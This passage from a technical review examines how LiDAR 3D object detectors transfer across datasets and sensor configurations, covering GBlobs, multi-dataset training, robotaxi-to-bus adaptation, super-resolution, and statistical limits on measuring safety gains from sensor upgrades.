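The Gaussian description itself contributes little to the gain from GBlobs. In the transfer from Waymo to KITTI, the mean over the three classes was 46.8 with ordinary coordinates, 65.3 with only positions relative to the voxel, and 67.8 with GBlobs, so almost nine tenths of the gain comes from removing absolute position. A test from nuScenes to KITTI is consistent with this. Adding the covariance to the ordinary coordinates raised the mean from 21.1 to 22.5, while replacing the coordinates with the covariance raised it to 37.6.

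On nuScenes, GBlobs closes only about 16 percent of the gap across the three classes, with most of the gain coming from cyclists. Malić and colleagues found that 94 percent of the occupied voxels in nuScenes contain just one or two points, too few to compute a useful covariance. Sparse target data therefore keeps the remedy from working well, but this doesn't show that sparsity caused the original loss.

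When 90 percent of the points were removed from KITTI's test scans, a SECOND detector trained on full KITTI scans still scored over 10 points higher with GBlobs than without. But for a detector trained on nuScenes, ordinary coordinates worked better than GBlobs once the KITTI scans became much sparser than the training data.

The same limit appears with distance. In October 2025, Malić and colleagues described how they used GBlobs to win a contest on detecting objects in simulated scans from LiDARs in unfamiliar positions. GBlobs beat ordinary coordinates only up to about 28 metres, so their entry used a second detector beyond 30 metres. GBlobs raised mAP from 87.9 to 89.6 on the validation scans, but those scans came from familiar sensor positions, so the gain doesn't measure transfer to new positions.

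### Training on several datasets at once

MDT3D, by Soum-Fontez and colleagues, trains a detector on three datasets and tests it on a fourth, without using any data from the fourth in training. It draws the same number of scans from each training dataset, so that Waymo doesn't dominate, and merges the datasets' classes into broader ones. It splits Waymo's single vehicle class into small, medium and large by volume. It also pastes labelled objects from one dataset into scans from another, so that the detector relies less on an object's surroundings.

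The table gives CenterPoint's mean AP over classes. Malić and colleagues ran the same test with GBlobs, but without pasting objects between datasets.

| Tested on | Best single source | MDT3D | Three sources with GBlobs | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 43.0 (ONCE) | 41.8 | 53.9 | 47.4 |
| ONCE | 28.8 (Waymo) | 32.3 | 37.8 | 60.2 |
| nuScenes | 7.2 (Waymo) | 11.0 | 8.2 | 18.4 |
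| Waymo | 13.0 (ONCE) | 6.4 | 23.8 | 40.2 |

The MDT3D paper reports a score of 38.2 for ONCE, but Malić and colleagues point out that its class scores average 32.3. The gain over training on Waymo alone is therefore 3.5 points (11 percent of the gap), not 9.4.

On nuScenes, MDT3D closes 34 percent of the gap that the best single source leaves. Its training sources, KITTI, ONCE and Waymo, all have denser sensors than nuScenes, so the detector can't have learned from a similar one. More varied streets, cars and scan patterns probably explain the improvement. On Waymo, MDT3D does worse than training on ONCE alone, perhaps because two thirds of its scans came from KITTI and nuScenes, which are very poor sources for Waymo.

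Training on a mix of datasets mainly protects against the worst outcomes. For small vehicles in KITTI, a detector trained on Waymo scored 11.6, one trained on ONCE scored 55.5, and the mixed-training method MDT3D scored 35.2. This makes mixing attractive when a developer doesn't know the target dataset in advance, though a developer who does know it can do better by choosing a single source dataset to suit it.

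Conflicting labels may limit the benefit of mixing datasets. *UniFlow* (2025) trains on several datasets to estimate how each laser point moves between scans, a task that needs no object classes. On two datasets absent from its training, one recorded by trucks and one with a velocity-measuring LiDAR, it did 30.1 and 22.5 percent better than earlier models trained on single datasets. *UniFlow* suggests that conflicting labels could explain why simply combining datasets often makes detection worse. Detection and motion estimation differ in other ways, so the results hint at this explanation but don't test it. *LargeAD* (2025) uses several LiDAR datasets in pretraining, where the network learns to match laser features with features from camera images.

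### A robotaxi and a bus in the same country

In *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection*, Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita (2025) of the self-driving company TIER IV removed most of the differences in labelling and location by recording two datasets in Japan under the same annotation rules, one with a robotaxi and one with a bus. The robotaxi has one 128-beam LiDAR on the roof and several 16-beam units around it. The bus has no roof LiDAR because its body would block too much of the view. It carries 40-beam and short-range 64-beam units at the front, the rear and the front corners.

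The researchers trained CenterPoint in several ways and tested it on the bus data, using the nuScenes definition of mAP.

| Training | mAP | Cars | Buses | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi only | 53.1 | 72.0 | 36.4 | 65.0 |
| Robotaxi, then bus scans with automatic labels | 52.0 | 72.0 | 40.5 | 58.6 |
| Robotaxi, then 10% of the labelled bus data | 61.8 | 73.7 | 70.9 | 64.5 |
| Bus only | 62.0 | – | – | – |
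| Both vehicles | 64.5 | 75.0 | 86.6 | 63.9 |
| Both vehicles, then bus only | 65.1 | 75.7 | 87.9 | 61.9 |

The domain gap is 14 percent, far smaller than most gaps between public datasets. Using a tenth of the bus data (at most 1,300 labelled frames) closes 98 percent of the gap.

Even this small gap may exist mainly because the robotaxi data contain too few buses to learn from, rather than because the sensors differ. The bus class alone accounts for 6.9 of the 8.7 points that the tenth recovers. Adding the other vehicle's recordings also raised the bus score from 49.7 to 66.4 on the robotaxi's own test data, where the sensors were already familiar to the model. For cars and pedestrians, adaptation changed the scores by less than 2 points.

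The automatic labels came from a larger, slower detector and lowered mAP slightly, much as self-training had on thinned KITTI scans. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that the difficulty in moving a detector between public datasets is finding objects at all, whereas moving one between their own vehicles mainly requires refining the detections. Automatic labels are too inaccurate for this refinement, especially for small objects.

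In Tanaka and colleagues' experiments, joint training helped on both vehicles, and the robotaxi's score rose from 58.6 to 63.3. They cite MDT3D as evidence that joint training lowers accuracy on each individual dataset, but MDT3D's models were never trained on the target dataset, so its results can't show this.

Wei and colleagues also found that a small number of labels helped about as much as their whole distillation method. Without any labels, distillation raised PointPillars' score on nuScenes from 12.1 to 19.1. Training on 5 percent of the labelled frames, about 1,400, raised it further to 26.6.

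*CoIn3D* (2026) tested a change of sensors on identical scenes, though with cameras rather than LiDAR. It re-rendered nuScenes images as if Waymo's cameras had recorded them. An untreated detector scored an mAP of 0.126 and one trained for the Waymo layout scored 0.436. A detector with corrections for the layout scored 0.401, closing 89 percent of the gap. Because the scenes and labels stayed the same, the camera layout or flaws in the re-rendering must have caused the loss. The trials of LiDAR remedies on real data lack such a clean comparison.

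### Filling in a sparse scan

Super-resolution changes the test scan rather than the training data. It arranges a sparse scan as a grid of distances, and a network estimates the missing rows. When Wei and colleagues tried this in 2022 on KITTI scans thinned to 32 beams, the score fell from 65.9 to 62.6. With simple interpolation instead of a network, it fell to 54.6. They attribute the drops to false points that distort the shapes of objects.

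Newer networks do much better. In *Sensor Domain Adaptation for 3D Object Detection via LiDAR Super-Resolution* (2026), Goo, Zeng and Boehm thinned KITTI from 64 beams to 16, then filled in the missing beams with three networks: LiDAR-SR (2020), TULIP (2024) and their own FLASH (2025). They ran four detectors on the results without retraining them. The table gives mAP at moderate difficulty.

| Detector | 16 beams | LiDAR-SR | TULIP | FLASH | Real 64 beams | Gap closed by FLASH |
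|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 12.7 | 15.9 | 39.0 | 42.7 | 49.8 | 81% |
| SECOND | 9.4 | 16.7 | 32.0 | 40.3 | 52.0 | 73% |
| PointRCNN | 6.2 | 12.7 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 49.9 | 78% |
| PointPillars | 10.5 | 15.9 | 30.2 | 39.8 | 49.5 | 75% |

These shares aren't comparable with the earlier ones because the reference here is the dense scan. The gap therefore includes both the information that the sparse scan lacks and the mismatch with the training data. FLASH predicts the missing surfaces rather than measuring them. It learned to do so from other KITTI scans, which the same sensor recorded in the same region, and its predictions may be worse elsewhere.

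The untreated scores are also suspiciously low. Goo and colleagues report an average of 10.5 over three classes. Wei and colleagues' PointPillars scored 47.5 for cars on 16-beam KITTI scans, which would give an average of at least 15.8 even if it found no pedestrians or cyclists. Something besides the missing beams may have lowered Goo and colleagues' starting point, and if so, part of the recovery is unrelated to density.

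TULIP already closes half of PointPillars' gap, although Goo and colleagues write that the detector barely improves until the reconstruction is very good. They didn't compare super-resolution with retraining. Eskandar and colleagues got large gains on 16-beam scans just by training PV-RCNN on thinned scans, without a second network in the car. Super-resolution is most useful where a developer can't retrain the detector.

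Cameras can supply information that a sparse LiDAR misses. *FUTR3D* (2022) shows a scene in which four LiDAR beams plus cameras detected a distant car that 32 beams alone missed. This is a single example, but the roadside tests in RESOLVE found a similar benefit on average. In *Temporal and Spatial Representation Learning for Multimodal Low-Beam 3D Object Detection*, Wang, Sun and Zhao (2026) also use past frames to predict the current scene. Their network learns to make low-beam features resemble high-beam ones, and it weights prediction and observation by their uncertainty. They report significant improvements on KITTI and nuScenes. However, we can infer little about causes from these gains, because cameras also help detectors that have a dense LiDAR.

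### Whether the remedies improve forecasts

None of these trials measured forecasts, which may improve much less than detection scores. For detectors trained on Waymo and tested on KITTI, GBlobs raised the car score by 59 points in 3D but by only 21 in bird's-eye view (from 66.7 to 87.3). Much of the 3D gain therefore comes from the vertical fit of the box, which hardly matters for predicting a path along the ground.

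A forecaster depends heavily on velocity and heading, and tuning for detection can even remove information it needs. To improve mAP, the main criterion in the contest on sensor positions, Malić and colleagues stopped their detector from predicting velocity and cut the weight of size and heading errors to a twentieth.

*UniFlow* comes closest to forecasting because it estimates motion, but only between scans. Training the forecaster on perceived tracks still gives the clearest improvement in forecasts, though it doesn't correct the detector's errors. Researchers could easily extend the trials by passing a detector's output, with and without each remedy, through the same tracker and forecaster on a target dataset that includes tracks.

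### When a fleet changes its sensors

TIER IV's study suggests how a company can handle a mixed fleet. Tanaka and colleagues trained one base model on recordings from all vehicles and then fine-tuned a separate version for each sensor setup. They argue that many operators can accept one model per setup because operators know which vehicle will run it. The best version froze the first and last parts of the network during fine-tuning and scored 65.6 on the bus, half a point more than fine-tuning everything. Without repeated training runs, that difference could be due to chance. Tanaka and colleagues don't say whether TIER IV's working vehicles use these models.

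Robotaxi sensors are changing quickly. DiDi's R2, which had begun unmanned passenger tests in Beijing and Guangzhou by September 2026, has ten LiDARs among its 33 sensors, according to Gasgoo's *Standard Equipped with 10 RoboSense LiDARs, DiDi Robotaxi R2 Launches Passenger Services* (2026). Four of the LiDARs are "thousand-line" units with an angular resolution as fine as 0.05 by 0.025 degrees. At that resolution, a car 50 metres away would receive 34 or 69 lines, depending on which figure is vertical, compared with about 5 from the 64-beam sensor in Waymo's public dataset.

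An operator making such a change has old recordings that are sparser than the new scans, so thinning can't help. Of the remedies here, GBlobs has the best evidence for sparse-to-dense transfer, with its gain from nuScenes to KITTI, but labelling a modest number of new frames is probably more reliable.

Crash records can't show how much the denser sensor contributes to safety. A new robotaxi usually has new cameras, computers and software as well as new LiDARs, and it may drive on different streets at different hours. Many crashes also have nothing to do with detection, such as those in which another driver rear-ends a stationary robotaxi.

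Chance would be a problem even if only the sensor changed. Suppose two fleets drive the same distance in the same conditions, and the better sensor multiplies the crash rate by r. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each fleet needs roughly

n ≈ 15.7 / (ln r)²

crashes. For a 20 percent reduction that is about 315 crashes per fleet, and for a 5 percent reduction about 6,000. An operator would learn more by mounting the old and new sensors on the same cars for a few months and comparing what each detector misses.
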